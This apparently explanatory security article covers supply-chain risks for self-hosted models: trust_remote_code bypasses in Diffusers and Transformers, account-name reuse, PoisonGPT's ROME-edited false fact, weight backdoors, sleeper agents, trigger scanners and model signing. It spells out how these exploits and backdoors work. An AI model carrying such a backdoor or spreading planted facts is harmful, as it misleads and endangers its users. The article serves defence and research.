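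For models that someone else has converted or modified, KIberblick suggests checking how old the account is and whether its owner explains how they made the file. Mir2k was a new account with twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected to be released, such as Qwen4-27B. Anyone who searched for one of those models on its release day might have found Mir2k's repository first.

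A self-hoster has to check updates as carefully as first downloads, since Mir2k's templates were clean only for the first few days. Requesting a fixed commit keeps later changes out, but the chosen version also has to be checked, because Mir2k's first versions already contained the trojan.

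## The Diffusers flaws and reused account names: what loading a model by name fetches

Most programs that use a published model fetch it by name. A programmer writes one line that passes the account and model name, such as google/gemma-7b, to a function called `from_pretrained`, which downloads and loads the model. Hugging Face's Transformers library, mainly for text models, works this way, as does its Diffusers library, for models that generate images, video and audio.

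That line usually doesn't specify a version, and the account may have changed hands since the programmer wrote the line. Some repositories also contain Python code that runs when the model loads. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to stop unless the user has agreed to run that code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that Diffusers could run it even when the user had refused. Zafran, the security company where Zaban and Shani work, published the findings on 27 July, about three months after Hugging Face released a fix.

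### From a name to a loaded model

When a program loads a model by name for the first time, this happens:

1. The program asks the hub for the repository with that name. If the owner has moved the repository to another account, the hub redirects the request.
2. Unless the programmer has chosen a version, the hub picks the newest commit on the main branch and returns its 40-character code.
3. The program downloads a configuration file, which specifies what kind of model this is and which Python code can build it.
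4. It downloads the other files it needs and puts them in the cache, under the commit's code.
5. It imports the Python code. For most models this code is already on the computer, as part of the library. For some it comes from the repository.
6. It builds the model and fills in the weights. Transformers uses safetensors files if the repository has them, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*.

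Running the same line a month later may load a different model. If the creator has uploaded a new version, the program downloads it and leaves the old one in the cache, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*. A company that starts new servers every day could therefore run two versions of a model at once without anyone having decided to update.

### Models that bring their own code

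A configuration file can describe a standard model by listing the number and size of its layers, because the library already has the code for them. If a creator invents a new kind of layer, they have to supply the Python code for it, or every user would have to write that code themselves.

The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether this code may run. It is off by default. If a model needs its own code, the program should stop with an error that links to the file, so the user can read the code and decide whether to allow it. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` lets the code run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

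Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted about 46,000 repositories with custom code across five platforms. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) had custom code. The share was higher on two Chinese hubs, OpenCSG (3.20%) and ModelScope (4.65%). All 42 repositories on the two smallest platforms, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, had custom code.

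These figures are a rough guide to how often users have to turn the setting on. The researchers counted any repository with a "custom code" tag or a Python file under one of the usual names, and some of those models may load without the setting. But the percentage counts every model equally, however many people use it, and the study's example of a model with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025.

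Siddiq and colleagues also ran security tools on the code that could run during loading. One tool, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, mostly for a harmless programming habit. YARA, which looks for known signs of malware, matched 7.0% of them, but 83% of its matches were for a 3D-graphics file format. Another 8% were for signs that a program checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, which some malware does to avoid detection. In their conclusion, the researchers refer to such matches as malicious code, but in their results section they state, more accurately, that the matches do not confirm malicious behaviour.

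The file scanners Hugging Face uses, including PickleScan, found nothing in this code, but they mainly check saved objects such as pickle files, not Python scripts.

### What developers get wrong about the setting

Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions on developer sites about `trust_remote_code` and PyTorch Hub's equivalent. Some developers thought the setting only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version, or assumed it worked the same way for every model and library.

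The sample consists of people who had posted about the setting, often because something had failed, so it can't show how common these mistakes are among developers in general. But someone who mistakenly believes that `trust_remote_code=True` also pins the version may read today's code, approve it, and then run whatever the creator uploads next month.

Many of the posts were from people who just wanted a model to load. They can see in the error message which setting to change, and changing it takes seconds, while reading several hundred lines of someone else's code may take an afternoon. Some developers refused to turn the setting on and copied or rewrote the model's files instead. None of the five platforms ran custom code in an isolated environment, which would have limited the harm from a wrong decision.

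### A check that ran too early

In Diffusers, one part of the program downloaded the model and another imported its code. The first part checked `trust_remote_code`. It looked at the configuration and the list of files, and stopped if it found custom code that the user had not approved. The second part read the configuration again from disk, worked out which code to import, and ran it without checking whether the user had approved it.

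Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. It is dangerous whenever what the program checks can differ from what it later uses. In Diffusers that could happen in several ways, which the library's developers recorded as three separate flaws.

The simplest flaw involved a file name. When a user doesn't ask for custom code, Python represents the missing name with the special value `None`. The second part of Diffusers turned that value into text and looked for a file called `None.py`. The first part didn't look for that file, so a repository containing it passed the check and its code ran. In Zaban and Shani's version, the file also returned a working image model, so a user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

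Another flaw depended on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the remaining files in a second, each time from the newest commit. If an attacker changed the repository between the two requests, Diffusers would check the harmless version but run the malicious one. Zaban and Shani measured this window at about 0.3 seconds. Anyone who started a download after the change would have got the usual error, so the attacker would have had to change the files back and try again.

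Each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose that 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, at an even rate. That is 0.116 downloads per second, or an average of 0.035 downloads in a 0.3-second window. The attacker would have to make the change about 29 times, on average, to catch one person, and each attempt would appear in the repository's public history unless the attacker erased it. Users who already had the files in their cache were safe from this attack.

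The third record, OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), covers three more ways around the check:

- The user took the model from one repository and its custom code from another, but Diffusers checked only the first repository's files.
- The user loaded a model from their own disk and took the code from the hub. Diffusers had no model to download, so the check never ran.
- The user loaded a model from their own disk, and that copy contained custom code. Again the check never ran.

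The last case is the most troubling for self-hosters, because Diffusers gave a company that had copied a model to its own storage less protection than it gave someone who loaded the model straight from the hub.

Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to the function that fetches all custom code, whatever its source. Zaban and Shani date this release to 30 April 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May. OSV advises people who can't update immediately to search local copies for unexpected Python files before loading them.

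The None.py flaw and the last of the three cases above affected people who had never asked for custom code, so everyone with an older version of Diffusers should update. The Hacker News reports that the flaws affect anyone who loads models with custom pipelines, Diffusers' term for this kind of code, but that description is too narrow.

The number of people at risk is hard to estimate. The Hacker News cites 8.1 million downloads of Diffusers in July 2026, but automated systems install the same library repeatedly, and many of those downloads would already have been the fixed version. Zaban and Shani report no attacks that used the flaws.

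### A settings file that pointed to someone else's code

Transformers had a flaw that attackers could exploit without putting a Python file in the model's repository. One line in the configuration file was enough, according to MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-4372. The line set a field meant for the library's internal use, which selects the code for one of the model's calculations. If an attacker put the name of their own repository there, Transformers downloaded and ran code from that repository, whatever the user had chosen for `trust_remote_code`.

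The weights could have been in safetensors, and a search of the repository for Python code would have found nothing. A reviewer would have had to notice one odd entry in a settings file.

MITRE lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* narrows this to versions from 4.56.0 onwards, on computers with the optional "kernels" package. Pluto Security's account is more convincing because it identifies the release that introduced the faulty step. By its dates, the flaw went unfixed from 29 August 2025 to 4 March 2026. The public record appeared on 24 May. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that listed no known exploitation.

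Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw in Transformers. After a user has approved a model's code, some loading routes look up the newest commit again before fetching it. A creator with a good reputation, or someone who had stolen that creator's token, could swap in malicious code at that moment. Transformers prints a warning that the file is new but runs it anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, but Zaban and Shani's timeline gives no date for a fix.

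Another report, in September 2026, concerned code that Transformers saved to disk before asking for consent. One official rating put the severity at 7.8 out of 10, but Hugging Face argued for 4.3 because the code still did not run without the user's approval. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that a later, trusted model might load the saved file by mistake. In a reply included in CERT/CC's note, Hugging Face said the file's location includes the commit code, so two repositories can't share a location. On this evidence, Hugging Face has the better argument. Version 5.17.0 asks for consent before saving the code.

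### Old account names with new owners

Loading a model by name can also fetch the wrong files when every check in the library works. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, a Palo Alto Networks team, reported that the name of a deleted Hugging Face account became available again. A stranger could register it and create a model with the old model's name. Programs that still loaded the original by name would then fetch the stranger's files.

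Advice to check the account name, which would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter, is no use here because the name is exactly right.

The danger depends on what the original owner did. If the owner only deleted the account, programs that load the model fail until a stranger takes the name, so someone may notice and fix them. If the owner first moved the model to another account, as companies do after a merger, the hub redirects requests to the new location and the programs keep working. If the old account is then deleted and a stranger registers its name and uploads a model, the redirect stops and the programs start to receive the stranger's files without ever having failed.

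Saraf and Balassiano looked for such names in the model catalogues of two cloud companies. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy models from Hugging Face in a few clicks and put a green tick beside those that Google had verified. Several of the verified models belonged to deleted accounts. The researchers registered one of the names and uploaded a model that would connect back to their server. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they got control of the model's container, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

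They did the same with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. The model ran with the permissions of the Azure endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. Unit 42 describes this access as a first foothold in a customer's Azure environment. The team removed the malicious code from both models after the tests.

Outside the two catalogues, Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, some of them popular, that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. In some projects, such a model was the default, so a user who never chose a model would have fetched it. Kaggle, Google's website for data scientists, also offered such models.

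Google received the report in February 2025 and responded by scanning its catalogue every day for models whose accounts no longer exist and blocking their deployment. This helps with names that have been free for a while. But if an attacker registers a name within hours of its deletion, the next scan would miss it because the account would exist again.

Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face. Neither its article nor SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* describes a change by either company, and Unit 42 wrote that the risk remained.

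GitHub handles old names more strictly. According to its *Username reference*, when a user renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the old combination of account and repository name for any repository that people copied more than 100 times in the previous week. The stranger can still take the account name but can't recreate the popular project under it. A similar rule would cause a model hub very little trouble, since it would block a few combinations of names and leave the account names available.

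### What fixing a commit prevents

A programmer can set `revision` to a commit hash in the line that loads a model, so that the program requests that exact version every time. Hugging Face recommends this for models with custom code, and Unit 42 recommends it for all models.

Pinning a specific commit protects against reused names because a stranger who takes over a deleted account's name can copy the model's name, but can't make different files produce the same commit hash. The program requests a commit that the new repository doesn't have, so loading fails. The user loses access to the model but doesn't run the stranger's code.

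The programmer has to give the full commit code, because an owner can move a branch or tag.

| Problem | Does a fixed commit help? |
|---|---|
| Someone with a stolen token uploads altered weights | Yes, the program keeps loading the earlier version |
| A stranger registers a deleted account's name | Yes, loading fails |
| An attacker changes the files between two requests | Yes, both requests get the same commit |
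| The chosen commit contains a file like None.py | No, only the fixed library blocks it |
| The configuration points to code in another repository | No, that code can still change |
| The creator's first upload was malicious | No |

Custom code in a second repository needs its own fixed version, which programmers can set in Transformers with `code_revision`. This would not have protected users from CVE-2026-4372, because they did not know a second repository was involved.

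Custom code can also download other files while it runs. In the study by Siddiq and colleagues, Bandit gave 3,803 warnings about code in Hugging Face repositories that downloads from the hub unsafely, without fixing a commit. Even if a user fixes a model's version, its code could therefore still fetch the newest version of something else.

A program that loads a fixed commit also misses the creator's later corrections. If the commit disappears from the hub, an engineer under pressure may delete the setting to get the program running again. If a stranger has reused the account name, the program would then load the stranger's model, so a missing commit should prompt someone to check who owns the account now.

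### Internal mirrors and isolated loading

An organisation that keeps its own copy of a model (a mirror) on internal storage does not depend on who later owns the account. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 recommends checking the files thoroughly and then mirroring them.

Microsoft now does this for thousands of Hugging Face models, in a catalogue for its Foundry service that the companies announced in 2026 (Hugging Face, 2026). Microsoft downloads the weights once and stores them in Azure. Customers' deployments use the stored copy without connecting to the hub, so a stranger who later registered an old account name could not change what customers get. Hugging Face does not present the design as a response to Unit 42's report, but the design would have stopped the attack Unit 42 demonstrated, provided that Microsoft copied the model before the attacker registered the name.

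The catalogue accepts only safetensors weights. If a model needs custom Python code, the companies rework it, leave it out or review the code rigorously. Hugging Face also says the weights are validated against the model's published description. These descriptions rarely list hashes, so this check may not show that the files are the ones the creator uploaded.

Organisations with a mirror still have to keep Diffusers up to date, because older versions did not check local copies for custom code.

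Isolated loading limits the damage when a check misses something. It could work like this:

1. A machine with internet access downloads one fixed commit but does not load it.
2. Someone records the hashes and looks for Python files, pickle files and references to other repositories.
3. A second machine, with no internet connection and no stored passwords or tokens, loads the model and runs some tests.
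4. If nothing looks wrong, the files go to internal storage, where the machines that use the model can read them but not change them.

On the second machine, Transformers could not have fetched the attacker's code through CVE-2026-4372, because it could not have reached the other repository. The code in a None.py file would still have run, but it would have had no credentials to steal and no way to send anything out. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops Hugging Face's libraries from contacting the hub, but malicious code can ignore that setting, so the network has to block the connection.

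The machines that later run the model need similar limits, since some malware stays inactive during tests. A server that answers questions with a model usually has no reason to open connections to the wider internet. Jeremy Powell, head of security at the software company Sumo Logic, told Infosecurity Magazine that the defences that mattered most were "unglamorous" ones, including controls on outgoing traffic, separate networks, careful handling of credentials, and detection fast enough to keep up with an attack.

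## PoisonGPT: altered weights that file scanners cannot see

Isolated machines and strict network rules protect a self-hoster against malicious code, but a model can also do harm by giving a wrong answer. In 2023, the company Mithril Security published a language model that seemed to answer questions normally but named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon.

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe using an editing method called ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h". The page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, according to the AI Incident Database, but it did not disclose the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after their company made the experiment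 public.

Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises hateful statements. The models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%, though the article does not report either model's score. A hub that screened uploads with ToxiGen would have treated both models alike. However, ToxiGen does not cover the moon landing or general knowledge, so the result is weak evidence for the article's claim that the altered model works accurately on every other prompt. Mithril Security was developing a product to prove where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

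A history test would not help much either. In a test of 1,000 questions, one false fact lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points, and only if a question covers it. Comparing the two models' answers one by one is more sensitive than comparing their scores, but the user needs the original model and still has to include a question about the altered fact.

### How an edit changes one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigated where a language model stores facts and introduced ROME. Such a model passes text through a series of layers. In each layer, the attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately.

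The researchers gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). They scrambled the subject's name inside the model, which usually kept it from answering correctly, and then restored the model's internal values one place at a time. Restoring the feed-forward parts of the middle layers at the last token of the name strongly helped the model recover the right answer.

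Meng and colleagues therefore treat a matrix in one of those layers as a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject (the key) goes in, and a list that represents what the model associates with it (the value) comes out. An edit adds a simple pattern to the matrix:

new matrix = old matrix + (a column of numbers × a row of numbers)

The row controls which keys the edit affects, and the column controls what it adds to their values. Suppose the key for the moon landing is (1, 0), the key for the Eiffel Tower is (0, 1) and the row is (1, 0). Multiplying each key by the row gives 1 for the moon landing, so its value gets the whole change, and 0 for the Eiffel Tower, so its value stays the same. Keys in a real model have thousands of numbers and overlap slightly, so an edit also shifts some other answers a little.

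*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of this matrix in GPT-J as 16,384 × 4,096. The edit changes only this matrix, which holds about 67 million weights, or 1.1% of the model.

The side effects can still be large. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. ROME edits raised it from 17.8 to 44.5 on average in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in a Llama 3.2 model. A few edits ruined the model completely. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), newer editing methods have largely reduced such damage, which also makes harmful edits harder to notice.

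Holmov and colleagues also found that edits suppress the original fact without erasing it. Removing about 10% of the weights in the edited matrix restored the true answer for 82% of new ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. PoisonGPT may therefore still contain the fact about Neil Armstrong, and asking about it in a different way might have revealed it.

### Why a file scanner finds nothing

File scanners look for code or misplaced data. If PoisonGPT's weights were in safetensors, the file would have the same length as the original and the same header, which lists each matrix's name and shape. Only the values in one matrix would differ. A weight of 0.0132 is no more suspicious than one of 0.0127, because a weight's effect depends on the millions of weights around it.

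Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes malicious code, which malware scanners can look for, from behaviour hidden in the weights. It focuses on backdoors with a secret trigger, which are harder to find by chance than PoisonGPT's false answer to an ordinary question.

Such a backdoor can be very small. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. The altered model produced a chosen word when it received the trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked. Eight prompts are far too few to show that nothing else changed, and an altered GPT-2 drifted from its original about 61,000 times as much as the altered Phi-2 did.

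Tanveer also made models produce text formatted as a request to use a software tool, but did not test whether an agent would carry it out. Limiting what an agent may do would protect a self-hoster from such requests, wherever they came from.

### Altering a checkpoint or a published model

An attacker who edits a checkpoint needs write access to private storage, and the edit takes effect only if training restarts from the altered file. If the checkpoint contains both 16-bit weights and the 32-bit master copy, software can detect an edit to only one of them by rounding the master copy to 16 bits and comparing the two.

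One method of looking for poisoned checkpoints during training is to train each checkpoint briefly on clean data and measure how its weights drift. *BackFlush* (2026) points out that this method treats early poisoning as normal and misses backdoors added after the initial training.

An attacker who edits a published model needs only a copy of it and a plausible account, and users may not check much. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged for security problems and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in the code of at least one GitHub project. None of the recurring patterns of use in that code included a check of where the model came from. Many of the flags concern pickle files, so the figures do not show how often people use altered weights. They do suggest that a public warning does not stop people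 from using a model.

The flagged models had also been the starting point for 419 others. Someone who fine-tunes an altered model (trains it further for a particular task) may pass the alteration on under a new name that isn't misleading.

### Do implanted changes survive further training?

Cheng and colleagues edited models and then fine-tuned them on common-sense questions or other material unrelated to the edits. They compared 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. The table shows the share of facts for which the model gave the edited answer after 100 edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation by training a small set of added weights.

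| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-2 XL | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 2 | 86% | 76% | 23% |

Most edits in GPT-J survived fine-tuning, but fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 2 removed most of its edits. A self-hoster therefore can't count on fine-tuning to remove edits from a model. The study did not include ROME, so it did not directly test an edit like PoisonGPT's.

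Fine-tuning only the edited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning the whole model, but someone who suspects tampering may not know which layers were edited. Even when fine-tuning removed an edit, it did not always restore the correct answer. In one case, the original model gave Paris as the place where a man worked, the edited model gave Philadelphia, and the fine-tuned model gave London.

Backdoors with secret triggers can be harder to remove. Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger appears, and then tried to remove the behaviour with several kinds of safety training. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that these attempts failed, and that training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent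 Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised training method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models its developers tested. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which fine-tuning is the trigger.

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining still has far more training ahead of it than any of these experiments used. A false fact would probably fade during that training, because text about the moon landing, for example, would keep pushing the model back towards Armstrong. Ordinary text would not contain a backdoor's made-up trigger phrase, so the data would not directly correct the model's response to it. The backdoor might still weaken as training changed the model's weights.

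### Searching for a trigger nobody knows

Testing for a secret trigger by guessing is hopeless, since even a phrase of five tokens has more possible combinations than anyone could try. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that gets clues from the model itself:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects the text that follows under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often repeat the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
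2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may pay little attention to the trigger when it processes the question, its output may become less varied, and its answer may differ sharply from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

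The scanner can work without finding the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

Two other methods from November 2026 need different kinds of access. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) calculates a statistic from the weights without running the suspect model. Tanveer's scanner combines several tests and can use a clean copy of the model if one is available.

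| Method | What it has to do | Test models | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Run the model and read its internal values | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code |
| Khilar | Read the weights | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
| Tanveer | Read the weights and run the model | 22 models used to develop the scanner | 4 of 5 |

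Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would be far too high for scanning a whole hub. Tanveer's scanner labelled the fifth backdoored model "suspicious", but it gave all 17 clean models the same label, so it labelled none of them clean. Its "backdoored" label was always right in this test, so it may help to confirm a suspicion.

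Microsoft also compared its scanner with two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of the attacker's chosen output. BAIT won both language-model rounds of the TrojAI competition. ICLScan checks how easily a model picks up a new dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. Microsoft's scanner detected 100% of the backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, BAIT 92% and ICLScan 33%. Both older methods did worse than their developers had reported. Microsoft's team chose the models and trained nearly all the backdoors, so its own scanner may also do worse in someone else's test.

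### Backdoors the scanners miss

Microsoft's scanner works best when a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. Its developers acknowledge that it may miss triggers that vary with context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that almost match the trigger. The last step also needs a way to measure the harm. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts security flaws, but that program would not detect biased medical advice.

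The scanner would probably have missed PoisonGPT, because the scanner relies on the model having memorised examples from fine-tuning. Huynh and Hardouin changed the weights directly, so the model had no set of poisoned examples to repeat.

A trigger can also be a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter fans. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

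Khilar's statistic failed on eight models trained to evade it. The trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but it no longer ranked first overall.

Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal values, detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. In over 99% of comparisons, the probe scored a case with the trigger higher than one without it. Using the probes did not require knowing the trigger, but they may not work on other kinds of model or on a backdoor designed to evade them.

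### Finding an edit in the weights

Direct edits like PoisonGPT's leave a different kind of trace. They have to be strong to override what the model learned in training, so they stand out in the edited weight matrix. In Holmov and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL gave true answers an average probability of 4.5% before editing, while the edited models gave the false answers 87%.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used this to work out what an attacker had inserted. They trained a detector on 600 matrices with known edits. It correctly identified the new answer in 97.6% of ROME edits to GPT-J, the method and model used for PoisonGPT, and in 94.4% of edits involving kinds of fact it had not been trained on. It might therefore have been able to identify "Yuri Gagarin" as the inserted answer from PoisonGPT's edited matrix.

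They also split each edited matrix into simple patterns, ordered by strength, and removed the strongest. Removing the 14 strongest restored the original answer for 80% of the GPT-J edits. The best results were 80% for a Llama 3 model and 63% for Qwen2.5. Neither method requires the original weights.

To tell edited matrices from clean ones, the researchers counted how many different outputs a model produced as they removed more patterns. For GPT-J, the average was 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with clean ones. These averages do not give a false-alarm rate for a single model. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports accurate detection on GPT-2 XL but concludes that detection generalises poorly and that edits are hard to reverse without the original model. The detector that identified the inserted answers needs many examples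 of the same kind of edit, so it suits a known method like ROME much better than a new one.

### What a matching hash can settle

A user could have detected the edit without any of these methods by comparing the hash of PoisonGPT's weights file with that of EleutherAI's original. Any edit made after the release changes the hash, no matter how small the edit or how skilled the attacker.

Many models on a hub are not meant to be exact copies, so their hashes differ for innocent reasons. If someone has only converted a model to GGUF, a self-hoster can convert the original with the same program and settings and compare the results. If a modified model is in the original format, the self-hoster can use software to subtract the original weights from the modified ones. With PoisonGPT, the difference would be zero everywhere except in one matrix, which would be strange for a model supposedly improved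 by ordinary training.

None of this helps if the change came before the release. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a harmless example, Gaperon-8B. During pretraining, its creators planted a trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Every genuine copy contains the trigger and has the right hash. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies the same family of models and warns that triggers learned in pretraining may use the model's normal circuits, so detectors that look for unusual internal activity could miss them.

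The same would be true if an intruder had altered a private checkpoint before the release. A self-hoster has only the finished weights, so they would have to rely on scanners and on testing the model's behaviour.

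## Model signing: proving that a file is the one its creator released

Comparing hashes reveals an altered model only if the user has a trustworthy hash of the original, and every update needs a new hash. With signatures, the user only has to find out once who signs a creator's models, and can then check every later release against that signer.

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format that works with any type of model file. The free program model-signing implements this format.

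### Signing and checking a model

To sign a model, the creator runs the program on the model's folder:

1. The program computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which the creator publishes with the model. The model's own files stay the same.

The creator can sign with a private key and publish the matching public key for users. Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult, so the program's default method uses Sigstore, a service for signing software. The creator logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that account. Sigstore then records the signing in a public log, where entries can be added but not changed. After the certificate expires, the log still shows that the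 creator signed while it was valid.

The user's program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains that verification, unlike signing, has no sensible default settings.

Suppose a laboratory signs a model made up of three files, and an attacker alters one of them. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

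| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the download |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| config.json | a94b | 03df |
| tokenizer.json | 5e20 | 5e20 |

The weights are intact, but verification fails because the settings file has changed, perhaps to make Transformers fetch the attacker's code, as CVE-2026-4372 allowed. If the attacker writes the changed file's hash, 03df, into the manifest, the laboratory's signature no longer matches the manifest. The attacker can sign the new manifest, but the user's program rejects that signature because it carries the attacker's identity. Adding a fourth file, such as None.py, also makes verification fail because the manifest doesn't list it.

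The attacker's last option is to delete the signature file. The user's program then has nothing to check, so the attack succeeds unless the user refuses unsigned models.

Signing only the weights would have left config.json unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that such partial signing is common and that open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, because people treat templates and settings as files they can freely edit. Mir2k's attack depended on an altered chat template.

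### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone in control of a particular key or account signed a list of files, and that the user's files match the list. It does not prove that the model was trained honestly or is harmless. Gaperon-8B, for example, could carry a valid signature from its creators even though it contains a planted Latin trigger.

A signature also doesn't prove that the account's rightful owner made it. If a thief signs through Sigstore, the public log records the signature, so the owner can discover it if someone is watching the log. A thief who signs with a stolen private key need not leave any entry.

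*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI, proposes signing other claims too, such as which dataset a creator used or how a model scored on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, and a user who finds the claim was false can stop trusting that signer. Checking how the weights were produced requires other methods, such as repeating part of the training.

### Signatures against the attacks in the other cases

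| Attack | Would checking the signature expose it? |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces a file through an open storage link | Yes, if the user checks before loading the file |
| An intruder alters a model on the hub | Yes, if the user learned the signer's identity somewhere else |
| A stranger takes over a deleted account's name | Yes, unless the expected identity is just that account name |
| An impostor signs its own model | Only if the user knows who the real signer is |
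| A thief signs with the creator's key or account | No, though a public log may reveal it later |
| Someone alters a checkpoint before the creator signs | No |

A malicious or compromised hub could still remove a model's signature, or deliver an old version that the creator signed before discovering a fault. CoSAI therefore overstates the protection when it writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of such a hub altering a model. NVIDIA also instructs users of its hub to download the certificate from the same service as the model and signature, so an intruder who controlled that service could replace all three. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

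Automatic signing can weaken the protection further. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype in which the hub signed each model during upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity. Creators did not have to change how they worked, but anyone who stole a creator's login could upload a model and have it signed as that creator's, and an intruder who controlled the hub's identity system could sign as anyone.

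The case study also suggests that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor. They would still have to read the signer's name, because under this system the fake Privacy Filter could have had a valid signature from Open-OSS, and a hurried visitor might have been reassured by a "signed" label.

Unlike fixing a commit, checking signatures lets a user accept a new version from the same creator.

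### Most people run a converted copy

Many self-hosters run quantised GGUF files made by someone other than the model's creator. The creator's signature covers the original weights, so it cannot verify the quantised file. The person who made the GGUF file can sign it, but the signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor.

A user could check a converted file by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The missing details include the compiler and processor type, which matter because small differences in rounding can change the stored weights.

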